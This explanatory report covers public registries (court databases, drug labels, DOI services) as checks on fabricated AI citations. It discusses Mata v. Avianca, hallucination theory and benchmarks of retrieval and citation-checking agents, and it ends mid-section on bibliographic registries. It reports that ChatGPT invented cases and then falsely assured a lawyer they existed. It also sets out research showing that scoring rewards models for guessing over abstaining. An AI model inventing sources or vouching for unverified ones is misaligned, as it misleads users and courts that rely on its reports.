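# Public registries as a check on AI fabrication: evidence, funding, access and policy

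## What is an authoritative public registry, and how can an AI system check against one?

Courts, drug regulators, scientific societies and non-profits keep public registries, which are records that others use to establish which judgments a court has issued, what a medicine's label permits, or which article a reference number identifies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often refer to such records, and some of the records they refer to do not exist. Software can look up many of these records, so researchers, companies and courts have begun connecting AI systems to registries, either while a model writes or after it finishes, hoping to reduce fabrication.

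The best-known failure of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata claimed that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied on March 1, 2023 with a brief that cited many precedents. Avianca's lawyers could not find most of them. The judge could not find several either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the opinions, but they submitted only excerpts.

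Judge Castel (2023) found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that ChatGPT had made up six of the decisions cited in *Mata v. Avianca*. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a panel of three real judges, a docket number and a page in the Federal Reporter, the standard series of US appeals court opinions. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. When the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. The sanctions included a letter of notice to each judge whom the fake opinions named as author (Justia, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, 2023).

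### Fabrication, misattribution and omission

Castel checked the citations inside the fake opinions and found different kinds of error. *Varghese* is a fabrication, meaning output that names a case, paper, code or fact that does not exist. Its text also cited a real decision, *In re Rimstat*, with the right name and page, as authority on the federal bankruptcy stay, but *Rimstat* concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct. This is misattribution, which means citing a real record for something it does not say. Omission means leaving out a record that bears on the question. ChatGPT's first answer to Schwartz was that the time limit depends on the law of the country where the plaintiff sues, and it cited no case law. Castel pointed to real decisions, including *Ireland v. AMR Corp.*, in which courts interpreted the treaty as intended to make time limits uniform across countries.

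Some errors fall between these categories. The brief cited *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121. No such case exists, but the citation leads to a real page containing a different case, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) call this a case name mismatch, one of five error types they drew from actual court filings. The others are citations to nothing, wrong page references within the right case, altered quotations and misstated holdings. *Petersen* is best treated as a fabrication with a genuine identifier, which a careless check can easily miss because the identifier matches a real case.

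Misattribution also includes citing a source for a claim it does not address. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark of 3,396 claims about court decisions, separates such claims from those that a decision refutes. An invented detail that the opinion never mentions, such as the length of a defendant's sentence or the name of the trial judge, does not contradict the text, so a reader who looks only for contradictions will miss it.

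### What makes a record authoritative

An authoritative registry is a maintained collection of records that a field or the law treats as the reference. A canonical record is the single entry or official text in it that people check copies and claims against. A persistent identifier is a stable string that points to one such record. In law, "576 U.S. 644" points to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, in volume 576 of the United States Reports at page 644. In publishing, the digital object identifier (DOI) 10.2196/97520 points to the entry that a journal deposited for *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026). In medicine, the canonical record of a drug's approved uses and doses is its label or package insert, and the identifier is a drug code, such as the National Drug Code in the United States.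 In chemistry, 50-78-2 identifies aspirin in the registry of CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society.

Some records are authoritative by law. Chinese regulations make the package insert the binding reference on a drug, which is why Liu and colleagues in Shanghai built their prescription checker on inserts. Other records are authoritative because a government or treaty body has given one issuer the job, as with the World Health Organization and its disease codes, or only because a whole field relies on them. The Federal Reporter combines legal authority with common use. An appeals court's opinion has legal force because the court issued it, but lawyers cite it by volume and page numbers from a private publisher, West, and those numbers carry weight because courts and lawyers all use them.

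A public record that anyone may see can still cost money to read. US court opinions are public, but Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its subscription to another service, Fastcase, gave it limited access to federal cases. He testified that he turned to ChatGPT as a last resort after his searches on Fastcase failed. He also knew of free sites where he could have typed in a citation and read the decision.

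A registry that people can read for free may still be closed to AI systems, which need permission to query it in bulk and sometimes to copy and store its records. CourtListener, a free case-law database, limits automated use. Its *Citation Lookup and Verification API* accepts 60 valid citations a minute, and heavier use requires a membership or a commercial agreement with Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs it. The Shanghai team decided against two richer drug references, Micromedex and UpToDate, because both require a licence and an outside connection. Liu and colleagues at Princeton trace some of their citation checker's failures to the difficulty of getting citation data and page numbers for opinions that are formally public.

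### Why models invent identifiers

A reader cannot infer from a case's name which page it starts on. Identifiers are arbitrary in this sense, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanation of invented facts on that property.

A model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus and so comes to assign a probability to any string. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a yes-or-no problem. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them with the model: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of errors in what the model generates then obeys

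error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements wrongly sorted) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at that one threshold. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. For identifiers, |V|/|E| is also negligible. For example, the third series of the Federal Reporter has roughly a million volume-and-page pairs, and a given case starts at one of them. So a well-trained base model that cannot tell true citations from false ones will write false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

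How many facts a pretrained model gets wrong depends on how rare those facts are in its training text. The key quantity is the singleton rate, the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. It comes from an estimator of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors about country capitals, which appear constantly. By the same logic, a model should be more reliable on a landmark judgment than on an obscure trial-court ruling.

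The theorem assumes facts with no pattern, but legal citations have some pattern. Volume numbers rise over time, so a model can learn which year goes with which volume. The *Mata* order is consistent with this. For eight of the false reporter citations, Castel gives the real case at that volume and page, with its date. The false citation has the same year as the real case in all eight, and the same court in four. ChatGPT got the format and years right and guessed the rest, which is presumably why the citations looked convincing.

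Academic references show a similar split. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, cite earlier tests in which models got titles right most often and DOIs least often. In their own test of three models with web search switched on, accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Part of that gap may come from search engines that had not yet indexed the recent papers, rather than from the models' memory.

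Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring is the reason guesses that originate in pretraining survive the later training meant to remove them. Most tests of AI models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

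Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error loses three points, so a model should say "I don't know" unless it is more than 75 percent sure. But changing the benchmarks may not be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the same incentive to training on human preferences, because the people who rate answers often prefer a confident one to a hedged one.

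### Four ways to use a registry

Suppose a lawyer in Schwartz's position wants authority on whether two courts can have jurisdiction over the same claim, and the draft might cite *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, retrieves text from the registry before the model writes. Software splits the registry's opinions into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. It converts the lawyer's question in the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. RAG is the usual form of grounding, which means having a model answer from external records it is given. The search can't return a passage from *Petersen*, because no such opinion exists, and the model now has real cases to cite. The search may also find authorities the lawyer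 did not know to ask for, so RAG can help with omission.

RAG does not check the model's output, so it will not catch the error if the model still writes *Petersen* from memory. Retrieval can also always find a nearest passage, however poor the match, and two opinions can share a vocabulary but decide different things, so the model may misattribute a claim. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted test questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them. When it did not, the models often hallucinated instead of abstaining.

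Exact-match insertion looks up a record by its identifier instead of searching for text with a similar meaning. In the Shanghai system, software reads the drug code on a prescription, finds the entry with the same code among 583 package inserts, and copies five fields, such as indications and dosage, into the prompt. If no entry matches, the pharmacist sees an alert. Given a question about *Petersen* that cites "905 F. Supp. 2d 121", a legal version would fetch the opinion that starts there, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, and give it to the model. The opinion would reveal the mismatch, but the model or other code would still have to act on it.

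The method requires an identifier. Schwartz typed "show me more cases", which contains none, so there was nothing to match. If an identifier is genuine but wrong, the lookup returns the wrong record. A model can also make false statements when it has the right record. With the inserts in the prompt, the Shanghai model still made at least one hallucinated statement on 10 of 213 prescriptions, down from 42 without them.

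A connector lets the model send its own queries. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as a way to avoid building a separate integration for every data source. Whoever runs the registry sets up a server that lists its tools and the inputs each one takes, and the AI application passes that list to the model. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the application sends the request to the server and adds the reply to the text the model is working from. The model then continues and may make another request. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), counted 10,000 active servers by December 2025, when Anthropic donated the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation.

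Free Law Project runs one of these connections. An assistant using it could search for *Petersen v. Iran Air* and find nothing, look up the cited page and find *ISS Marine* instead, read that opinion, and then follow the later cases that cite it. In principle, this handles all of the errors, since the lookup catches fabrication, the reading catches misattribution, and further searches catch omissions. In practice, the result depends on whether the model makes the query and how it uses the reply. People can fail in the same way, as Schwartz did when he looked for *Varghese*, could not find it, and still stood by it in court papers.

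A post-hoc check leaves the writing alone and inspects the finished draft. Free Law Project's lookup tool first runs a parser that picks out each volume, reporter and page and tidies the abbreviation, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". It then compares the result with a database of about 18 million citations and returns a code for each:

- 200: the citation is in the database.
- 404: the citation is well formed, but the database has no match.
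- 400: the reporter is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422".
- 300: several cases match. "1 H. 150" could be a case from Ohio or one from Hawaii.

*Varghese* should fail this test because its supposed first page, 1339, falls in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins at page 1291. *Petersen* could pass, because a real opinion begins at 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, and the tool will return a 200 code if its database holds that opinion. A checker that reads only the code would then accept the fake citation. The reply also contains the name of the case at that page, so comparing the names exposes the problem. A 404 code does not prove that someone invented the case, since no database holds everything, and this one does not look up statutes or law journals.

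String matching cannot detect misattribution, in which a correctly written citation points to a source that doesn't support the claim. A person or model has to read the cited page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, measured how well models do this. Fourteen model configurations received a passage of legal text with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page or document, and had to answer yes or no to whether the source supported the claim. When Verma had swapped in an unrelated case, they caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors. When only the page number within the right case had changed, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Errors in Verma's labels may explain a little of that shortfall, since legal analysts agreed with the labels 84 to 88 percent of the time and a neighbouring page can sometimes support the same point.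 On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, 60.6 percent, but also flagged 34.9 percent of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5 percent of the wrong pages and flagged only 4.1 percent of the valid citations.

A check run after the AI has written its answer can't detect a legal authority the answer left out, because there is no citation to look up. Finding a cited case in the registry also doesn't show whether a later court has overruled it. Checking that requires a citator, a service that tracks how later judgments have treated earlier ones.

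Accuracy also depends on when the model checks the record. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a model that could consult publishers' records while writing a reference with a two-stage process, in which the model wrote the reference first and then revised it against the record. The single-stage model introduced errors into correct material at a rate of 4.8 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the two-stage process.

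### Accuracy and honesty

A statement is accurate if it is true. An honest system asserts only what it has grounds to believe. A model that guesses a page number is not being honest, even if the guess is correct. A model can also be honest but inaccurate, as when it faithfully repeats an error in a registry.

Questions with no true answer are a fairly good test of honesty. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test that asked 57 models to classify 200 species names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The names were made up, so any classification was baseless. Depending on the model, the share of names given a classification ranged from 0.5 to 92 percent. None of the models had a registry to consult, but the best of them still abstained almost every time.

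A lookup directly improves accuracy by replacing a remembered string with the recorded one, or by removing a string that matches no record. Its effect on honesty is indirect. The lookup gives the system evidence, and an empty result is an excellent reason to report that no record turned up, but the system still has to report it. Kalai and colleagues make this point about search in general, noting that scoring that rewards guesses still rewards them when the search fails.

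*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and concludes that, if the proof is right, the practical aim is to manage and disclose hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues answer with a toy example of a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates but is nearly useless as a general assistant. For citing records, though, it is roughly what one would want, because it works like a registry lookup that returns "I don't know" when there is no matching record.

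Developers can impose that rule from outside the model. The Shanghai system uses ordinary code to raise its no-match alert, regardless of what the model would have written. Similarly, a tool for lawyers could withhold any citation whose page and case name do not both match a record. It would then cite only cases it can show to exist, even if the model still guesses. The rule would not check the sentence beside the citation, so the model could still attribute a holding to a real opinion that does not contain it.

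## Do open case law and statutes reduce invented legal citations?

By mid-November 2026, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, listed more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide dealing with material that AI systems had made up, up from 1,455 in mid-May. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

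Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, and some in which AI use remained an allegation. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed. One decision can also cover many errors. The entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones. So the total measures how often courts write about the problem, and it could rise because more people use AI or because opponents have started checking. We can't calculate an error rate from it, since nobody knows how many filings drafted with AI contain no false citations.

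The mix of filers is similar in Britain. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 percent of 100 entries to litigants without a lawyer and 18 percent to lawyers or law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones.

Public prosecutors have also cited cases that do not exist. In October 2026 the High Court in London heard a challenge to a Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decision to continue a prosecution. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision cited a non-existent 2024 authority, *R v J*, three times. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The claimant's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the propositions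 attributed to *R v J*. The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. They did not explain how the citation got into the record, so there is no finding that AI produced it.

In July the CPS had admitted putting two AI-hallucinated case citations before the same court in an extradition appeal. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the citations first appeared in grounds that the CPS drafted, junior counsel repeated them in submissions, and nobody spotted them when the court considered permission to appeal.

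Lawyers in England could have checked all of this for free. In 2025 the High Court, in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, included the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' database of judgments in its list of authoritative sources for checking AI research. Lee knew of two or three British incidents in February 2025 and had collected 100 by October 2026. Canada has an even simpler arrangement, a single free database called CanLII with nearly complete coverage of judgments since 2001. An Ontario tribunal remarked in 2025 that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Open records can reduce invented citations only if a person or a piece of software consults them, and the experiments below measure what happens when one does.

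### Early tests, with and without a legal database

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on case law without giving them anything to look it up in. The questions covered federal cases sampled from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts. Some had a known answer, such as which court decided the case. For others, such as the central holding, the researchers had no answer key, so they asked the same question twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2 88 percent. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases, which fits the idea that models get rare facts wrong.

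Asking a model the same question twice doesn't catch a wrong answer that it gives both times. Liu and colleagues at Princeton later checked 300 of the answers about holdings against Westlaw. The original labels marked 115 of the 300 as free of hallucination, but only 42 answers passed the check. The published hallucination rates were therefore probably too low, at least for holdings.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025; preprint 2024) tested tools that do retrieve sources. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, had built on their own databases. Those databases are far more complete than any free one. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, a much broader definition than inventing a case.

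Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI had the same rate, but more than 60 percent of its answers were incomplete, so it avoided many errors by not answering. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33 percent. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 percent.

The gap between 43 percent and 17 percent may not be due to retrieval alone, because the companies' tools may have differed from GPT-4 in their underlying models and instructions as well as in their databases. Many of the questions were also deliberately awkward. It is safer to conclude that the tools still made many errors despite having access to a nearly complete legal library.

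Magesh and colleagues traced the errors to several causes. A single document rarely settles a legal question, so the tool has to find and combine several. Sometimes the search returned passages that resembled the question without answering it, or relevant authorities that did not apply because they came from another jurisdiction or a later court had overruled them. The models also misread what they retrieved and accepted false premises in questions. When the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, Ask Practical Law AI did not point out that she had joined the majority. A larger collection of judgments would not fix this last error, but a model could fix it by checking the question against the text of *Obergefell*.

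### Invented cases in ChatGPT's drafts

Liu and colleagues measured fabrication directly. They collected court filings in which AI had invented citations, derived prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models. One prompt was a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees she says she can't afford. Each model had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so people without lawyers would probably have used these models.

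The researchers checked the drafts' more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if, as with *Petersen*, the name and the page belonged to different cases. They did not check whether the real cases supported the arguments, so the rates below exclude misattribution.

About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

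These percentages apply to single citations, and a brief has many. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one invented case 22 percent of the time at the GPT-4o rate and 74 percent of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures. Still, a model that gets about 93 percent of its cases right can produce a brief that nobody should file unchecked. The newer models also wrote more citations per document.

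The GPT-4o models cited less famous cases than the GPT-3.5 models did. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had over 500 later citations, compared with a low of 105 for GPT-4o. Obscure cases are harder for a reader to check and, by the singleton argument, should be harder for a model to remember. But obscurity does not explain why the error rate went back up, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and included the release with the fewest errors.

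Liu and colleagues conclude that better models will not solve the problem. Their eight models, all from OpenAI, are weak evidence for a forecast, and the company has since replaced all of them. The experiment varied the model but not its access to records, so it gives a baseline for how often models invent cases but does not show how much a registry would reduce that rate.

### Checking a brief against CourtListener

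The same researchers then tested whether AI can find false citations in existing text. They built a set of 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are the answers about holdings from *Large Legal Fictions*. The full set contains 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them have errors. All the scores come from a test portion of 390 texts.

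Each model did the task both with only the text and its memory and as an agent that chose a series of actions and saw the result of each. The agent kept a running list of every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt, marked as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each of up to 30 steps, it could look up a citation in CourtListener, search CourtListener by keyword, open an opinion, search inside that opinion or search the web, and it then updated the list.

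Liu and colleagues scored the models on recall (the share of planted errors that a model found) and precision (the share of its flags that pointed to a real error). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model can't get a high F1 by flagging everything.

| Model | Recall, no tools | Recall, with tools | F1, no tools | F1, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
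| GPT-5 | 63.1% | 82.8% | 51.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.7% | 59.8% | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.9% | 57.7% | 23.1% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 65.3% | 34.5% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5% | 47.1% | 21.6% | 22.9% |

Every model found more errors with the tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash also raised so many more false alarms that its F1 score fell, though the drop is within the margin of error. Even GPT-5, the best of the five, had a precision of 47.6 percent with tools, so more than half of its flags were wrong. A clerk using it would catch most of the errors but also spend a lot of time checking citations that were fine. In practice, a larger share of flags would probably be wrong, because about a quarter of the citations in this set are faulty and most real briefs have a lower error rate.

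The comparison doesn't isolate the registry's effect, because the agent had CourtListener, web search and the running list, while the other version had none of them. In the action log, about 90 percent of GPT-5's actions were lookups or searches in CourtListener, or reading and searching opinions, and only 8.7 percent were web searches. The case-law database therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement. A run with the list and web search but without CourtListener would have shown how much the database contributed.

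The web searches did matter for some citations. One brief cited *Evans*, 1996 WL 451054, a Westlaw number for which CourtListener had no match. GPT-5 left the citation pending and searched the web. It found a court document in a law school's archive with the same number and the name Joy Evans, and marked the citation as real. Weaker models more often flagged real citations as hallucinated when CourtListener had no record of them. Of 129 such citations, Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9 percent and GPT-5 flagged 24 percent.

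GPT-5's recall with tools depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% |
| Name and page belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| Holding misstated | 84.0% |
| Quotation altered | 82.6% |
| Wrong page within the right case | 18.2% |

The first two rows are the errors in *Mata*, and the agent was close to perfect on them. The perfect score is a little inflated, though, because the test portion seems to contain only about 30 non-existent citations, which the researchers made by changing a volume, page or reporter to an implausible value. For example, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" cites a series of California reports that does not exist. ChatGPT's inventions in *Mata* had the right format and plausible years. A lookup should catch those as well, but a model working from memory would find them harder to detect, so this test may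 understate how much a registry helps with realistic fakes.

The misstated holdings also need careful interpretation, because about 260 of the 416 in the full set come from *Large Legal Fictions*, where each text is one model-written sentence followed by one citation. In a real brief, the agent has to work out which part of a long argument each case is meant to support.

No model caught more than 25.5 percent of the wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing data, since free databases generally lack the official page breaks, which come from commercial publishers. An agent can find the right passage in the right opinion and still be unable to tell whether it is on page 511 or page 514. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because Verma's models were given the text of the cited page and still missed many of the wrong page numbers. Adding page numbers to the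 free records would help, but models would probably still miss this error more often than the others.

The agents missed some of the remaining errors because of how they used their steps. GPT-5 took 16.9 steps per excerpt on average and reached the 30-step limit on more than a third of them, which accounts for a quarter of the missed errors that the researchers examined. It often repeated lookups that had already failed. Sometimes it found a quotation, searched for it again in slightly different words, got no result and lowered its confidence in a correct answer. Reading opinions was the best use of steps. GPT-5 spent 46.6 percent of its actions searching inside opinions it had already opened, while Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, spent only 16.4 percent on searching opinions and half on citation lookups.

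The excerpts had a median of two citations each. The longest brief the researchers collected has 193 pages and over 1,000 citations, so checking it in full at this pace would take thousands of steps.

The agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, years before ChatGPT. One lawyer had typed 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659, and another had written *Fuentes v. Shervin* instead of *Fuentes v. Shevin*. These briefs had gone to federal appeals courts, where citation standards are high.

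### CourtListener's lookup page and connector

CourtListener, the database that supplied most of this evidence, has a web page where anyone can paste in a citation and go to the case. The page looks up one citation at a time, and if someone pastes in a longer passage, it looks up only the first citation it finds. The programming interface can check a whole brief at once, but it is for developers. Litigants without lawyers make up most of Charlotin's list, and one who has a 20-citation draft from a chatbot must either do 20 lookups or find software that does them.

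The connector, released in May 2026, partly fills this gap. O'Diah explains in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's Full Functionality* that it gives an assistant dedicated tools for the most common tasks, including search and citation verification. For everything else it has two general tools, one that lists what a part of the database accepts and one that sends the query. This keeps the list of tools short, so it takes up less space in the text the model works from. A model can use these tools to read federal court filings as well as opinions.

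Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants* suggests asking the assistant to check every citation in a brief and flag the unknown ones. This requires a free CourtListener account, and non-members get enough access for occasional use. Lissner (2026), in *For 30 Days, We're Doubling Free and Member Access to Our AI Connector*, announced a temporary increase in access in July after the tool proved popular.

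A match still shows only that the case exists, not that it supports the argument or remains good law. According to Hicks, Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples marked up by more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Until it is ready, a user has to pay for a commercial citator or look through the later cases. The connector can find those cases, but a model would then have to read them and decide whether any overrules the first. The commercial tools in *Hallucination-Free?* made mistakes in this kind of judgment.

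O'Diah writes that an answer built on CourtListener data is "categorically different" from one that even the best model gives alone. That is plausible for invented cases, given what the Princeton agent did with the same database. But O'Diah works for the organisation that makes the connector and offers no measurements. The claim still needs to be tested by having one model draft the same briefs with and without the connector.

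Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, has come closest to such a test. In 2026 it tested AI-written briefs using case law from CourtListener and filings from Free Law Project's archive of federal court records. In part of the test, the models searched through the connector. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Hicks gives no scores and does not compare a model's performance with and without the connector. Both organisations also have something to gain, since Harvey sells the kind of product it tested and Free Law Project supplies the data.

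The cases in these examples were real, but the models used them wrongly. A citator could catch the decisions that had been set aside, though no registry records which arguments a client should keep.

Harvey's other tests don't provide the missing comparison. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes a set of US case-law problems that leading models failed to solve even with web search. Harvey picked the problems because models failed them, so the set can track improvement but can't show how often a model fails on ordinary work. Harvey has also released an open-source version of its Legal Agent Benchmark, which grades long legal tasks instead of single questions. Independent researchers could adapt it to run the comparison.

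### Statutes

Checking a statute differs from checking a case because a legislature can rewrite a section without changing its number, while a published opinion rarely changes. Court rules can change in the same way. Since December 1, 2023, the text of Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has required the party calling an expert witness to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions. If a model quotes the earlier wording in a new brief, the quotation is genuine but outdated, and a lookup of "Rule 702" will still succeed. To catch the mistake, the software has to identify which date matters and fetch the text that was in force then. For a dispute about a 2022 trial, that might be the earlier wording.

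Finding the authoritative text can also be difficult. Congress has enacted roughly half the titles of the United States Code as law in their own right. The other titles are only evidence of the law, and if their wording differs from the acts Congress originally passed, the acts prevail. Britain's legislation website keeps earlier versions of many acts, so a program can retrieve the text as it stood on a given day, although the editors take time to add some amendments.

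Checking whether a citation exists works well for cases but much less well for statutes. A made-up volume and page will seldom match the first page of a real case, so a lookup usually exposes it. Codes number their sections more or less in order, so a model that guesses a number within the right range will often cite a real section. Any invention is then more likely to be in the wording it attributes to that section.

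In the British insolvency case *Cork v Smith* (2026), a junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons used AI to research a point of law, and it produced false text presented as one of the Insolvency Rules. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026), misleading statements then went into two letters to the court. Judges almost always decide this type of application on paper, but the judge was concerned enough about the statements to order a hearing.

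Software could catch a misquoted statute fairly easily. The words of a statute are themselves the law, so a program can fetch the official text and compare it with the quotation character by character, without interpreting what a judge meant. Paraphrases are harder to check because a section may depend on a definition or exception elsewhere in the act that someone must also read.

Retrieval during drafting gives less protection than one might expect. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that Westlaw's tool attributed a statement to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not appear in them, even though Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has their full text in its database. The model either did not receive the relevant passage or did not follow it, and nothing checked the answer against the official text afterwards.

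CourtListener's citation lookup does not cover statutes, and the Princeton benchmark contains only errors in case citations, so the strongest evidence on open case law does not directly apply to statutes. One study that does include legislation, *Reliability by Design* (Dantart, 2026), tested twelve models on 75 drafting tasks in Spanish law. The models worked first from memory, then with basic retrieval from a collection of legal texts, and then with a more elaborate system that re-ranked the results and checked its own answers. Lawyers assessed the citations to judgments and regulations without knowing which system had written them. A citation counted as false if the source did not exist, the details were wrong or the source had no bearing on the argument.

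By this measure, 26.8 percent of citations were false without retrieval and 8.3 percent with basic retrieval. Pure invention made up 48.1 percent of the errors without retrieval but only 2.5 percent with retrieval, where most errors were misreadings of real sources. This matches the pattern in the American studies.

The figures deserve little trust. Dantart reports a false-citation rate of 0.046 percent for the elaborate system, averaged over all twelve models, but the lowest rate listed for any model is 0.11 percent, and an average can't be lower than every number in it. The caption to the breakdown by model refers to "simulated empirical variability", so it is unclear how much of the data came from real runs. According to the abstract, basic retrieval cuts errors more than a hundredfold, but the reported rates show a threefold drop. Dantart also does not separate regulations from judgments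 in these results, so even accurate totals would not show how much an official code reduces false statements about legislation.

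## Do bibliographic registries reduce invented academic references?

Academic references should be easier to check than legal citations. Publishers register most new journal articles as they publish them, and anyone can search the records for free. Researchers who study AI-written references mostly use four registries, which identify papers in different ways.

Crossref, a non-profit whose members are mainly publishers, registers DOIs. The first part of a DOI belongs to the publisher, and the publisher chooses the rest. In 10.2196/97520, the DOI of the Shanghai prescription study, 10.2196 stands for JMIR Publications. PubMed, a service of the US National Library of Medicine, gives each biomedical paper its own number. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar collect records from Crossref, PubMed, preprint servers and elsewhere, merge the ones that seem to describe the same paper, and assign their own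 identifiers. They therefore include many papers that have no DOI.

A reader who clicks on a DOI goes to the publisher's page for the paper. A program that sends the same DOI to Crossref receives the record the publisher deposited, which normally gives the title, authors, journal, date, volume and pages. If Crossref has no record of the DOI, it returns an error. This doesn't prove the DOI is false, because other agencies also register DOIs. The preprint server arXiv, for example, registers its DOIs with DataCite.

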